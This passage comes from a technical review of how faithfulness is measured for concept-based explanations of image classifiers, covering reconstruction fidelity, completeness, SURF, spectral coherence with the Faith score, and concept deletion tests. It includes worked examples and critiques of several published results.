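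They attribute the poor result for clustering to its scores, which record only the cluster each position belongs to. They also suggest why NMF does worse than PCA. PCA can subtract an average before it looks for directions and add it back afterwards, and it allows negative numbers. When the number of concepts increases, PCA keeps its existing directions and adds another, but NMF has to refit all of its concepts together.

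Fidelity improved with more concepts. With 30 or more, classifying with the PCA or NMF surrogate instead of the original network reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%. For fields where explanations have to be right, Zhang and colleagues propose the option of discarding the network's final layers and classifying with the surrogate, whose explanation of itself has a fidelity of 100%. This is reasonable in some settings, though the explanation no longer describes the original network.

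The loss of accuracy probably understates how often the surrogate disagrees with the network. If the surrogate corrects some of the network's mistakes but makes the same number of new ones, its accuracy matches the network's even though many of its labels differ.

The set-up also made high scores fairly easy to reach. Each extractor was fitted to images of only one class. For labels, Zhang and colleagues considered only the top five classes as candidates, and for logits they tested only the true class. A surrogate that returned the average husky feature map for every husky photograph would presumably label all of them "husky". It would then agree with the network wherever the network was right, which for this ResNet50 was about 76% of ImageNet images. PCA obtains that average automatically when it subtracts the mean. The ranking of the three methods is still informative, but a label fidelity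 of, say, 90% is less impressive given this baseline.

### When better rebuilding gives worse predictions

A lower reconstruction error does not always bring the predictions closer to the original ones, so testing fidelity also requires running the network's head on the reconstructed activations. In *FACE*, Bhusal and colleagues report both the reconstruction error and how close the predictions are for a ResNet34 with 25 concepts, using 10,000 correctly classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

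| Method | Rebuilding error (mean squared) | Divergence between predictions (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

The methods rank in the opposite order in the second column. FACE's good result on predictions is expected, since its training penalises this divergence. Comparing ICE with CRAFT is more informative, because neither method uses predictions during extraction. Their order doesn't always reverse, however. On COCO, another collection of photographs, ICE again had the lower reconstruction error, but the divergences were practically equal (0.596 and 0.600).

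Bhusal and colleagues also looked at individual classes. For "train", CRAFT's reconstructed activations kept the right label on only 40% of the images. For "English springer", a dog breed, ICE and CRAFT both kept the label, but the probabilities shifted considerably.

A KL divergence is hard to interpret by itself, but Pinsker's inequality, which Bhusal and colleagues use for their theoretical guarantee, converts it into a limit on how much the predictions can differ. The share of probability that has moved between classes is at most √(KL/2), which is 33% for FACE's KL of 0.220 and 42% for ICE's 0.359. The true shifts may be much smaller, but the guarantee still allows quite different predictions.

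### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues ask a related question: could anyone recover the right answer from the concept scores alone? They measure this with the small network g that ConceptSHAP trains to turn concept scores back into activations for the classifier head. The completeness score is

completeness = (accuracy with the best g − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

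If accuracy is 90% for the network, 2% for random guessing and 80% for the concepts with the best g, completeness is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they match the network's accuracy.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that the main term has a closed formula in the simple case of one concept, either present or absent, and two possible predictions. The formula amounts to guessing the more common prediction for each value of the concept. Suppose half of the images show pointed ears, and the network predicts "husky" for 90% of those and for 20% of the rest. The best guess is "husky" when the ears are there and "not husky" otherwise, which matches the network 85% of the time. Realistic cases require training g, which the same paper notes can take a long time.

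Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts, so the gain from adding each concept in turn doesn't show how much that concept contributes. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 if an odd number of m concepts are present, where each is present half of the time. The full set has a completeness of 1, but removing any one concept reduces it to 0, because the missing concept can always flip the output. TCAV might not detect any of these concepts because it measures slopes.

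Yeh and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using an Inception-V3 network that was 90% accurate. The method started with 70 concepts, with 53 left after near-duplicates were removed, and reached higher completeness than k-means, PCA or ACE. This is expected, because its training maximises something very close to completeness. When they dropped that part of the objective, completeness fell sharply. In a text experiment, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, but choosing between two labels requires very little information.

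The completeness score compares accuracies, so it does not measure whether the surrogate and the network make the same mistakes. If each is right on 90 images out of 100, completeness is 1, but they may disagree on as many as 20 images.

Vielhaben and colleagues use the same word for a quantity that involves neither images nor accuracy. In MCD, completeness is the fraction of the class's weight vector w that lies outside the orthogonal complement, the subspace of everything that the concepts leave out:

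η = 1 − |w^⊥|² / |w|²

In the worked example, where the complement is the line through (3, −6, 2), η is 0.43 for class A, although the concepts reproduced 79% of A's logit on our image. The two figures differ because A's weights have a large component along that line, while the activations have only a small one. For class B, η is 0.99. η therefore measures how much of the network's rule for a class the concepts could express. It does not measure whether that part of the rule matters on real photographs.

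It also rises with the number of dimensions, whatever the concepts are. A random subspace with half of the layer's dimensions would capture half of w's squared length on average. The values of 0.65 to 0.79 that Grobrügge and colleagues report for HU-MCD on ten ImageNet classes are therefore hard to interpret. The lowest was for "airliner" with 11 clusters and the highest for "police van" with 20. Vielhaben and colleagues mostly use η as a stopping point, adding concepts until it reaches 0.5.

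MCD has a third kind of completeness, in which the concept contributions, including the complement's, sum exactly to the logit. This holds for any set of concepts, so it cannot distinguish a good set from a bad one. In Vielhaben and colleagues' example of a police van photograph, the complement covers mainly the background and contributes negatively, so the contributions of the concepts the user can look at add up to more than the logit.

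### Testing the explanation that the user sees

Kumar and Ahuja object to the surrogates of both ICE and ConceptSHAP. In their view, a surrogate represents the calculation a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. For the husky table, that calculation is three multiplications and a sum. ICE's test instead rebuilds all the channel values (2,048 in a ResNet50) and sends them through the head. ConceptSHAP's test relies on a trained network that isn't part of the explanation. If a good score depends on steps the reader never sees, the explanation does little to help the reader understand the prediction.

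Neither surrogate uses the importance values that accompany the concepts. For class A, the explanation should list weights of 1 and 5. If a programming error changed them to 0.3 and 0.6, the rebuilt logit would still be 6 and the reported fidelity would not change, even though the user would see the wrong weights. Kumar and Ahuja also complain that both tests cover only the predicted or the true class.

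Their own measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), adds up the explanation as it stands:

surrogate logit for class i = Σ (importance of concept k for class i) × (score of concept k)

We sum over the concepts of class i, then add back the class's constant. For class A, SURF gives 6 with the correct weights and 0.9 with the false ones. However, one image may not expose an error. If we swap the two correct weights, the total is still 6 because both concepts have the same average score. On an image with average scores of 2 and 0, the correct weights give 2 and the swapped ones give 10. So we can use SURF to check individual weights only if the test images contain the concepts in different proportions.

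Kumar and Ahuja support the point about complexity by counting arithmetic operations. In their test, SURF's surrogate needs 200, ICE's needs about 614,000, and ConceptSHAP's, which has a million trained parameters, needs 205 million.

The figure for ICE overstates the difference. With a linear head, anyone can multiply the concept vectors by the class weights in advance, which reduces ICE's surrogate to the same short sum. This does not work for ConceptSHAP's surrogate. The objection about importance values is stronger and applies to both methods.

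SURF reports two errors, each averaged over the test images:

logit error = average over all classes of |y − ŷ|

probability error = ½ Σ|p − p̂|

Here y and p are the network's logits and probabilities, and ŷ and p̂ are the surrogate's. The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the worked example, the logit error is (1.625 + 0.125)/2 = 0.875. With only these two classes, class A's probability is 68% under the network and 27% under the surrogate, so the probability error is 0.41.

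Kumar and Ahuja want to measure error in both logits and probabilities because each measure has limitations. Logits have no fixed scale, so an error of 2 may be large for one network and small for another, and averaging over a hundred classes gives little weight to the error in the predicted class. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but softmax makes those of unlikely classes so small that errors in their logits may not show.

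### A check with random explanations

There are no explanations with known degrees of faithfulness to test a measure against, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three that can be ranked by faithfulness in advance. They used a ResNet50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes.

The perfect explanation has one concept per class, the direction of that class's weight vector, and uses the vector's length as the concept's importance. The second explanation keeps these directions but draws the importance values at random between 0 and 1. The third draws the directions at random too. A sensible measure should give the first explanation a perfect score and the others progressively worse ones. The table shows the share of labels each surrogate kept, with the probability error in brackets, averaged over ten runs.

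| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% (0.000) | 9.0% (0.865) | 100% (0.000) |
| Random importance values | 100% (0.000) | 9.0% (0.865) | 97.5% (0.862) |
| Random concepts and importance values | 3.3% (0.882) | 97.6% (0.125) | 1.3% (0.883) |

ICE's test detects random concepts but, as its formula implies, not random importance values. SURF detects both. With random importance values, its probability error rises from 0 to 0.862 and its logit error from 0 to 2.70, yet 97.5% of the labels stay the same, which is another reason not to rely on labels. Presumably a photograph's activations align so much better with the direction of its own class than with any other that this class still scores highest under almost any positive multiplier.

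ConceptSHAP's test wrongly ranks the random explanation above the perfect one, with 97.6% agreement with the network's labels against 9%. This does not follow from the definition. Yeh and colleagues ask for the best possible g, and some g recovers the logits from the perfect explanation, because those logits are simple multiples of the concept scores. The 9% is therefore probably low because training failed to find that g. When Kumar and Ahuja trained g with a different loss, it kept about 6% of labels for all three explanations. The 97.6% is also odd, because the surrogate's logits were off by 168 on average. A measure that depends this much on how its surrogate trains is of little use for ranking explanations, even if its definition is sound.

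Passing the check is a modest achievement, though, because the perfect explanation teaches the user nothing. It accounts for "husky" with a single concept that amounts to "looks like a husky", yet it gets the highest possible SURF score. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a study of whether people understand the concepts.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven extraction methods on the same ResNet50, which classifies about 96% of the test images correctly. Each method found five concepts per class, or five subspaces for MCD and HU-MCD. CDISCO takes its concepts from a singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. The last row repeats the random explanation from the check for reference.

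| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder, which also came first on two other convolutional networks, puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. ICE keeps 98.9% of the labels but has a probability error of 0.628, because a surrogate can rank the right class first and still give it far too little probability. If the network gives "husky" 90% and the surrogate gives it 27%, with the rest spread thinly over other classes, the label is unchanged and the error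 is 0.63.

The last row shows the results for an explanation made of random numbers. Four of the seven methods have a slightly higher logit error than this random explanation. It produces logits close to zero, so its error of 3.17 is roughly the average size of a logit in this network.

CRAFT's concepts preserve nine labels out of ten, so they seem unlikely to be as uninformative as random directions. Part of the problem may be scale. CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in an output each concept causes. These indices are never negative and are not in units of logits, so there is no reason to expect a logit from multiplying them by concept scores. One can reasonably reply that a user who sees a concept score next to an importance value will try to combine them, and that SURF shows how inaccurate the result is. But the test then evaluates CRAFT's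 importance values at least as much as its concepts.

MCD and HU-MCD have an advantage in this respect. Kumar and Ahuja set the importance values for both methods by projecting the class weights onto the concept directions, as SURF's sum requires. They leave out the orthogonal complement because users cannot interpret it, so for these methods SURF measures how much of the output was in the complement, which had made the methods' sums exact. The methods' subspaces also contain several directions each, so five subspaces can hold more information than five single vectors.

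The comparison is uneven for other methods too. The sparse autoencoder learned 505 concepts for all classes together, five times the number of classes, and used the five most active ones for each activation vector. ConceptSHAP started from only 100 concepts for all classes, because computing its importance scores for more takes a great deal of computation. Kumar and Ahuja expect that it would do better with a larger set. They also used another group's version of the ConceptSHAP code, which they had to modify.

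### Concepts on other classes' images

SURF needs the concepts of all 101 classes to compute all 101 logits for a photograph of a husky. It calculates the "school bus" logit from the school bus concepts, which most methods find using only pictures of school buses. Kumar and Ahuja regard this as a main cause of the large errors, because concepts fitted to one class describe the activations of another class badly. They expect the problem to be worst for ICE and CRAFT, which calculate concept scores nonlinearly.

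How much this should count against a method depends on what its explanations are for. An ICE user who asks why a photograph got a high husky score will only see husky concepts, so the quality of the bus concepts on dogs does not affect the answer. The husky logit has a weight of only about one in 101 in the logit error, because all the other logits belong to other classes. A column for the error on the predicted class alone would help to separate the two problems, but the benchmark does not have one.

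People often want to know why the network chose "husky" over "wolf", and a probability always depends on the competing classes. To answer such questions, an explanation has to reproduce the wolf logit accurately on a picture of a husky. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also call class-specific concepts a restrictive assumption, and share their concepts across classes. The sparse autoencoder's lead fits this view, since its concepts come from images of every class. But it differs from the other methods in many ways, so its lead may have other causes, and ConceptSHAP, which also uses shared concepts, did very badly.

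In the ICE experiment, more concepts gave better fidelity. But when Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts under SURF, the results for ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The same issue may explain this, since extra husky concepts can describe huskies in more detail without describing buses any better. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, until their gains levelled off.

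Kumar and Ahuja propose using this levelling-off point to choose the number of concepts, which would be better than picking 10 or 25 by habit. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so adding concepts that no longer reduce the error makes little sense. Under SURF, HU-MCD did better than MCD only with few concepts, and MCD overtook it as the number grew. This qualifies an earlier result from Grobrügge and colleagues, who had found HU-MCD more faithful than MCD in a deletion test. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because it is unclear how to delete one concept without disturbing others.

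### Only the last step

SURF works only at the network's final layer, because cutting the network earlier leaves a non-linear head, whose output no fixed set of weights will reproduce. SURF therefore cannot check the sub-concepts that CRAFT takes from earlier layers. Kumar and Ahuja leave non-linear heads to future work.

Rebuilding tests don't have this restriction. Zhang and colleagues define theirs for any layer, since the tester only has to feed the rebuilt feature map to the rest of the network. But when the test uses an earlier layer, more of the calculation takes place inside layers that the explanation does not describe, which is what Kumar and Ahuja object to. At the final layer, the surrogate is simple enough to follow, but it covers only a weighted sum, and the feature extractor has already done nearly all of the computation needed to recognise the husky.

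## Spectral coherence and the Faith score

A surrogate's outputs can be close to the network's on average without following how the network's outputs change from image to image. In *CoherentICE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2024) therefore added a second measure to ICE to show whether the surrogate's and network's outputs rise and fall together. They argued that accurate concepts are meaningful only if they are consistently accurate. A year later they included this measure in the Faith score, which they used to evaluate TraNCE, their autoencoder method.

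### The case against fidelity alone

In the TraNCE paper, Akpudo and colleagues cite work on forecasting to argue that the usual error measures are unreliable on small samples, mishandle zeros, reward bad predictions of small values and give outliers too much influence. The complaints about zeros and small values apply to the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the corresponding true value. They hardly apply to Zhang and colleagues' relative error, which uses totals, so one logit near zero has little effect on it.

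Akpudo and colleagues also object that existing concept methods rely on fidelity alone. They overlook CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues tested by rebuilding the activations with only the most important concept, or without it, and measuring how the output changed.

Their more basic objection, that fidelity does not measure consistency, is fair. Suppose the network gives four husky photographs logits of 9, 10, 10 and 11, and the surrogate returns 10 for all of them. The absolute errors add up to 2 and the logits to 40, so the relative error is 5% and fidelity, taken as 1 minus that error, is 95%. Fidelity is this high only because the logits are large compared with the differences between them, even though the surrogate gives the same score to clear and doubtful huskies.

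### From two series to a coherence value

In signal processing, spectral coherence compares two series recorded over time, such as the sea level at a coast and the water level in a nearby well. The water in the well follows the tide, but it rises less and a few hours later, so the distance between the two series at each moment would be large. For each frequency, coherence measures how much of the variation in one series can be explained by scaling and delaying the other by fixed amounts. It would be close to 1 at the frequency of the tides.

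To apply this to a classifier, we put the test images in a row and treat the network's logits f and the surrogate's logits f̂ as two series. A Fourier transform rewrites each series as a sum of waves. For the wave with frequency s, it gives complex numbers F(s) and F̂(s) that record the wave's size and timing. Leaving out a common scaling factor, we then need three averages:

G_ff = average of |F|²

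G_f̂f̂ = average of |F̂|²

G_ff̂ = average of F\*F̂ (where \* reverses the sign of the imaginary part)

The auto-spectral densities G_ff and G_f̂f̂ measure how strong the wave is in each series. The cross-spectral density G_ff̂ is large if the wave is strong in both series and the difference in timing stays the same.

The derivation starts by shifting the surrogate's wave so that, on average, it lines up with the network's. We then multiply the network's wave by any real number a and add the shifted wave. The squared size of the sum cannot be negative, and neither can its average:

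a²G_ff + 2a|G_ff̂| + G_f̂f̂ ≥ 0

A quadratic in a that never falls below zero has at most one root, so its discriminant, 4|G_ff̂|² − 4G_ff·G_f̂f̂, cannot be positive. It follows that |G_ff̂|² is at most G_ff·G_f̂f̂, and that the magnitude-squared coherence

γ²(s) = |G_ff̂(s)|² / (G_ff(s) · G_f̂f̂(s))

lies between 0 and 1. *Fourier Domain* (2022) credits this ratio to Bendat and Piersol, whose textbook Akpudo and colleagues also cite.

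The TraNCE paper prints a different ratio, with |G_ff|² in the numerator and G_ff·G_ff̂ in the denominator, so the surrogate's own spectrum is missing. For a surrogate that halves every logit, the printed ratio would be 2, outside the stated range of 0 to 1. The paper's derivation leads to the standard ratio, so the printed version is probably a misprint.

### Why one segment always gives 1

The averages require several measurements of each wave. Analysts usually get them by cutting both series into segments, transforming each segment and averaging over the segments. Suppose that at some frequency the network's wave has the values 2 and 1 in two segments. If the surrogate's values are 1 and 0.5, the coherence is

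(2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)² / ((2² + 1²) × (1² + 0.5²)) = 6.25 / 6.25 = 1

If they are 1 and 2, it is 16/25, or 0.64. If we use only the first segment, we get 4/4 = 1 in both cases. *A Dilemma for Coherence Calculation* points out that with a single segment the numerator always equals the denominator, so any two series get a perfect score. *On the alleged coherence between the global temperature and the sun's movement* (2013) calls such an estimate useless and recommends using at least about ten independent segments.

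Using too few segments also inflates the estimated coherence. According to *Generation of Correlated Time Series for X-ray Astronomy Applications* (2026), the estimate for two unrelated series averages 1/n for n independent segments. With four segments, the average estimate is 25%, although the true coherence is 0.

An evaluator could easily make the one-segment mistake. SciPy, a standard Python library, uses segments of 256 values by default, and ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so a class's images all fit into one segment. MATLAB's similar function, *mscohere*, cuts the series into eight overlapping segments by default. Akpudo and colleagues do not state their segment length in the paper, but they report coherence below 30% for some heat-map methods, which a single segment could not have produced.

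### The Faith score and the acceptance rule

The Faith score is a plain average:

Faith = (fidelity + γ²) / 2

The TraNCE paper's formula for fidelity is Zhang and colleagues' relative error, which is 0 for a perfect surrogate. With this formula, a perfect surrogate would get a Faith score of 50% and a surrogate that doubles every logit would get 100%. Higher fidelity is better in the paper's tables, so Akpudo and colleagues presumably subtracted the error from 1.

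Akpudo and colleagues also give a rule for using the two numbers. Users should accept concepts with high fidelity and high coherence, may accept concepts with low fidelity if coherence is high, and should reject concepts with low coherence even if fidelity is high. They don't define "high" or "low". The verdict depends only on coherence, so the Faith score, which weights the two equally, cannot reproduce the rule. The score is 75% when fidelity is 50% and coherence is 100%, which is acceptable under the rule, and also when the values are reversed, which presumably is not. Coherence, like fidelity, describes only the combined output, so the rule cannot be used to identify a single bad concept.

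The table below applies the score to four hypothetical surrogates. The network's logits are a long, randomly ordered series in which half the values are 10, a quarter are 9 and a quarter are 11. The coherence values assume many long segments, each with its mean removed.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Coherence | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every logit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Halves every logit | 50% | 100% | 75% |
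| Returns 10 plus a trace of random noise | 95% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Gives each image the previous image's logit | 92.5% | near 100% | about 96% |

The noise row supports Akpudo and colleagues, because a surrogate that would pass on fidelity can be found faulty by measuring coherence. How to judge the halving row depends on what the surrogate is for. A surrogate that halves every logit still ranks the photographs correctly, but its contributions add up to half of the score they should explain.

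The last row shows a more serious problem, because Faith is still about 96% when each photograph gets an explanation of a different photograph's score. A surrogate has to match the network on the same image, whereas signal processing can reasonably ignore a delay, since the well does respond to the tide hours later. Squaring also removes the sign, so a surrogate that reversed the sign of every logit would still have a coherence of 1.

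### Images have no natural order

A set of photographs has no natural order, unlike tide measurements taken over time, so a wave that repeats every ten images depends on how somebody arranged the files. An example with four photographs, A to D, shows how much the order can matter. Their network logits are 10, 8, 6 and 4, and their surrogate logits are 9, 8, 4 and 5. We split the series into two segments of two images each. Apart from its mean, each segment has only one frequency component, equal to the first logit minus the second.

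| Order | Network's differences | Surrogate's differences | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, then C, D | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| A, C, then B, D | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 0.94 |
| A, D, then B, C | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 0.80 |

Every row has the same predictions and the same fidelity, 86%. Using only two segments exaggerates the effect. More segments would make the estimate steadier, but the frequencies would still have no meaning.

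Coherence also depends on whether each segment's mean is subtracted, which SciPy does by default. If we keep the means, the coherence in the first row is 0.9996 at frequency zero and 0 at the other frequency. Any surrogate whose logits are all large and of similar size will have high coherence at frequency zero. Akpudo and colleagues define coherence separately for each frequency but report one percentage per class. Neither their paper nor the front page of their code repository explains how they combined the frequencies, treated the mean or ordered the images.

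The score can be read more charitably if the images are in random order. *Time and frequency domain methods for quantifying common modulation*, a paper on the firing of motor units in muscles, defines coherence for stationary processes, whose statistical properties stay the same along the series, and randomly ordered images meet this condition. But neighbouring images are then unrelated, so every frequency carries the same information, and the true coherence at each frequency is the squared correlation between the two sets of logits. Akpudo and colleagues also link high coherence to a positive correlation between the predictions. In the example the squared correlation is 0.75 in any order, and computing it requires no segments, so I expect it would serve their purpose better.

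If coherence is close to the squared correlation, it adds information that fidelity lacks. For one explanation of the Australian kelpie, a dog breed, Akpudo and colleagues report a fidelity of 94% and a coherence of 99.9%. The surrogate's logits would then lie almost on a straight line when plotted against the network's, with a scatter around the line of about 3% of their spread. Most of the 6% error would be a constant shift or a wrong scale, which an analyst could correct. A fidelity of 94% with a correlation near zero would be much worse, because no shift or rescaling could make the surrogate follow the network. The average of fidelity and coherence does not show which kind of error the surrogate makes.

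### The ResNet50 comparison

Akpudo and colleagues compared TraNCE with other methods on two dog breeds and two kinds of bird, using a ResNet50 and 32 concepts. The table gives their Faith scores for some of the methods, along with fidelity and coherence averaged over the four classes. LIME and Grad-CAM are heat-map methods.

| Method | Kelpie | Chihuahua | Macaw | Eagle | Mean fidelity | Mean coherence |
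|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraNCE | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| CRAFT | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| ICE with PCA | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| ICE with NMF | 97.4% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| ACE | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| LIME | 84.6% | 81.2% | 85.0% | 84.5% | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 59.7% | 56.5% | 67.5% | 64.4% | 91.5% | 32.6% |

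TraNCE ranks first for the two dogs, CRAFT for the macaw and ICE with PCA for the eagle. On average TraNCE leads CRAFT by about 0.05 points, though CRAFT is slightly ahead on fidelity alone. Akpudo and colleagues fairly describe the lead over other concept methods as marginal. But the results don't support their claim to prove that a valid decomposition of the activations should be non-linear, because CRAFT and ICE rebuild the activations linearly and do about as well.

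Coherence is between 98.8% and 100% for every concept method, so it hardly separates them. The Faith score averages coherence with fidelity, which roughly halves the differences in fidelity. TraNCE leads ACE by 7.1 points on fidelity but by only 4.1 on Faith. Fidelity is more informative, and it gives the same ranking of PCA, NMF and clustering that Zhang and colleagues found.

Scores this close to the maximum can also hide differences that other tests reveal. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compares four methods on photographs of the retina, and all four have an accuracy score of 0.99 or 1.00. On a test that removes concepts instead, their scores range from 0.455 for ICE to 0.954 for the method the paper proposes. The Faith score is an example of a wider problem that Kumar and Ahuja point out, in which each new extraction method comes with its own measure of faithfulness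 and nobody compares the measures with one another.

The low scores for heat maps are less informative than they seem, because a heat map does not predict a logit. Akpudo and colleagues compared the maps' activations with the network's logits anyway, but conceded that the comparison may be futile. Grad-CAM's coherence of 28.6% for the kelpie may also reflect no association, since two unrelated series would give about the same value with three or four segments.

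When a method does badly on one class, Akpudo and colleagues attribute this to the network's difficulty in classifying that class, not to the explainer. This argument is weak for a measure of agreement, because a surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

### Repeated and conflicting numbers

Several results in the tables appear to be copying errors. In the ResNet50 table, ACE and the heat-map method SHAP have identical fidelity, coherence and Faith scores for the chihuahua, the macaw and the eagle. For the kelpie, however, SHAP's coherence is 27.9% and ACE's is 98.8%. DeepLift, another heat-map method, has the same figures for the macaw and the eagle as AblationCAM has for the kelpie and the chihuahua. LIME's results for three classes on ResNet50 reappear under a different method on InceptionV3.

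Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM have the same scores on all four classes. This repetition is harmless because the two methods must agree on a ResNet50, where average pooling and a linear layer make the slope the same at every grid position. There is no such reason for different methods to match on different animals. In a table covering six networks, the macaw and the tiger cat have identical Faith scores on every network. At least one Faith score is also not the average of its two parts. LayerCAM's fidelity of 61.4% and coherence of 29.4% for the eagle average 45.4%, but the table lists 37.2%.

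The text and the tables also give different Faith scores for TraNCE. For the eagle on InceptionV3, the score is 96.7% in the text and 99.6% in the table, and for the macaw the scores are 98.5% and 99.2%. For the kelpie on ResNet50, they are 96.9% and 98.9%. The differences may come from separate training runs, but if so, scores vary between runs by far more than TraNCE's lead over CRAFT.

Akpudo and colleagues report 96.9 ± 3% for the kelpie, with coherence of 99.9% and fidelity of 94%. The ± 3% seems to be half the gap between coherence and fidelity, not the spread over repeated runs. Without a measure of that spread, the table cannot establish a ranking among TraNCE, CRAFT and ICE with PCA. ACE's position is also uncertain, since three of its four results may belong to SHAP.

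### Noise, warping and rotation

Akpudo and colleagues also tested how TraNCE responds to altered images. They added random noise at three strengths, warped the images by three amounts, and rotated them by 45, 90 and 180 degrees, keeping the number of concepts at 32. Noise reduced the Faith score, concept weights and similarity scores, and stronger noise reduced them further. Warping lowered the weights and similarity scores but reduced the Faith score by less than 5%. Rotation had little effect.

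They conclude that TraNCE passes these sanity checks, because its explanations reflect the network's behaviour. The evidence is limited, since they did not say in advance what result would count as failure, and they treat a falling score under noise and a stable score under rotation as equally good signs. They also applied the alterations during both training and inference, so a stable score may only mean that the autoencoder can learn to rebuild the altered activations.

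The warping result is the most useful of the three, and it is evidence against the score. Akpudo and colleagues report that warping can produce ambiguous concepts and misplaced prototypes, although Faith barely falls. The score compares only the outputs, so it does not measure errors in the pictures that a user would notice at once.

Their count of distinct concepts supports this. They treated concepts as clearly contrasting if the standard deviation of the concept weights was above 0.5. On the ResNet50, only 15 to 21 of the 32 concepts did, depending on the class. They describe the rest as duplicated, ambiguous or complex, but say this occurs "without affecting the Faith scores", which were above 92% for all nine classes. So at least a third of the concepts in an explanation can be redundant or hard to interpret while its Faith score remains high.

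## Removal and insertion tests of relevance

Neither fidelity nor spectral coherence can identify a concept that has no effect on the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards, since the network might recognise the dogs just as well on a carpet. The obvious check is to delete the concept and measure how far the class's score falls. In the worked example, class A has a rebuilt logit of 6. Deleting the second concept lowers it to 1, while deleting the first lowers it to 5.

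In practice, researchers usually estimate each concept's relevance in some other way and then use deletion to test the ranking.

### Ways to estimate relevance

With a linear head, the slope that TCAV measures is the concept's weight, which for class A is 1 or 5. The TCAV score is the percentage of images with a positive slope. Since each concept's slope is the same for every image here, its score is either 0% or 100%. Both concepts score 100%, although one has five times the weight of the other.

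Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. We start with no concepts, add them one at a time, note how much each raises the output, and average these gains over all possible orders. With a linear head the order makes no difference, and we get 1 and 5 again. Suppose instead that a network gives a photograph a husky score of 6 if it detects ears, fur or both. Whichever concept we add first raises the score by 6 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 3. Deleting only one of them would leave the score at 6, which would make both look irrelevant. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide its completeness score among the concepts. Shapley values take a lot of computation, since 25 concepts form more than 33 million subsets.

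CRAFT uses Sobol indices. It multiplies each concept score by its own random number between 0 and 1, repeats this many times, and records how much the logit varies. A concept's index is the share of this variance that would remain, on average, if all the other multipliers stayed fixed. The technique was first used to make heat maps, and *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that spreading the random numbers more evenly halved its computing time compared with the state of the art. For class A, the two concepts' variances are in the ratio 1² to 5², so their indices are about 4% and 96%. Squaring exaggerates the gap and removes the sign, so a concept that lowered the logit by 5 would also get 96%, even though deleting it would raise the logit.

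Relevance propagation starts from the logit and moves back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a relevance of 5 received 8 from one input and 2 from another, those inputs get 4 and 1. The shares can become very large when the inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 8 and −7.9, they would be 400 and −395. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat et al., 2023) compares two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, and the composite rule counts only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. In networks with ReLU, the ε-rule gives nearly the same result as multiplying each activation by its slope. A single backward pass covers every layer, so the method takes much less computation than Shapley values.

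### What a linear head settles

Fel and colleagues use three measures borrowed from work on heat maps to compare such estimators. In C-Deletion, they set the concept scores to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, and take the area under the curve of the network's output, so lower is better. C-Insertion starts with all scores at zero and brings the concepts back, so higher is better. C-μFidelity deletes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in output with each group's total importance.

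They prove that with a linear head, four estimators get the best possible result on all three measures. One multiplies the slope of the output with respect to a concept's score by that score. Integrated gradients does the same with the average slope between a score of zero and the actual score. Occlusion measures the change in output when one concept is deleted, and RISE averages the output over random maskings that leave the concept in place. With a linear head, all four rank the concepts by their contribution to the output, which is score times weight.

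In the worked example, deleting the second concept before the first takes the logit from 6 to 1 to 0, and the area under the curve is 4. The reverse order takes it from 6 to 5 to 0, with an area of 8. Since the logit is a sum, removing the largest remaining term at each step always gives the lowest curve.

The proof doesn't cover the slope alone or the Sobol index, although ACE, ICE and CRAFT rely on these. If two concepts have average scores of 2 and 0 on an image and slopes of 1 and 5, ranking by slope puts the second concept first, even though it is absent and deleting it changes nothing. Another estimator, VarGrad, measures how much the slope varies when noise is added to the scores. With a linear head the slope is constant, so VarGrad gives every concept an importance of zero.

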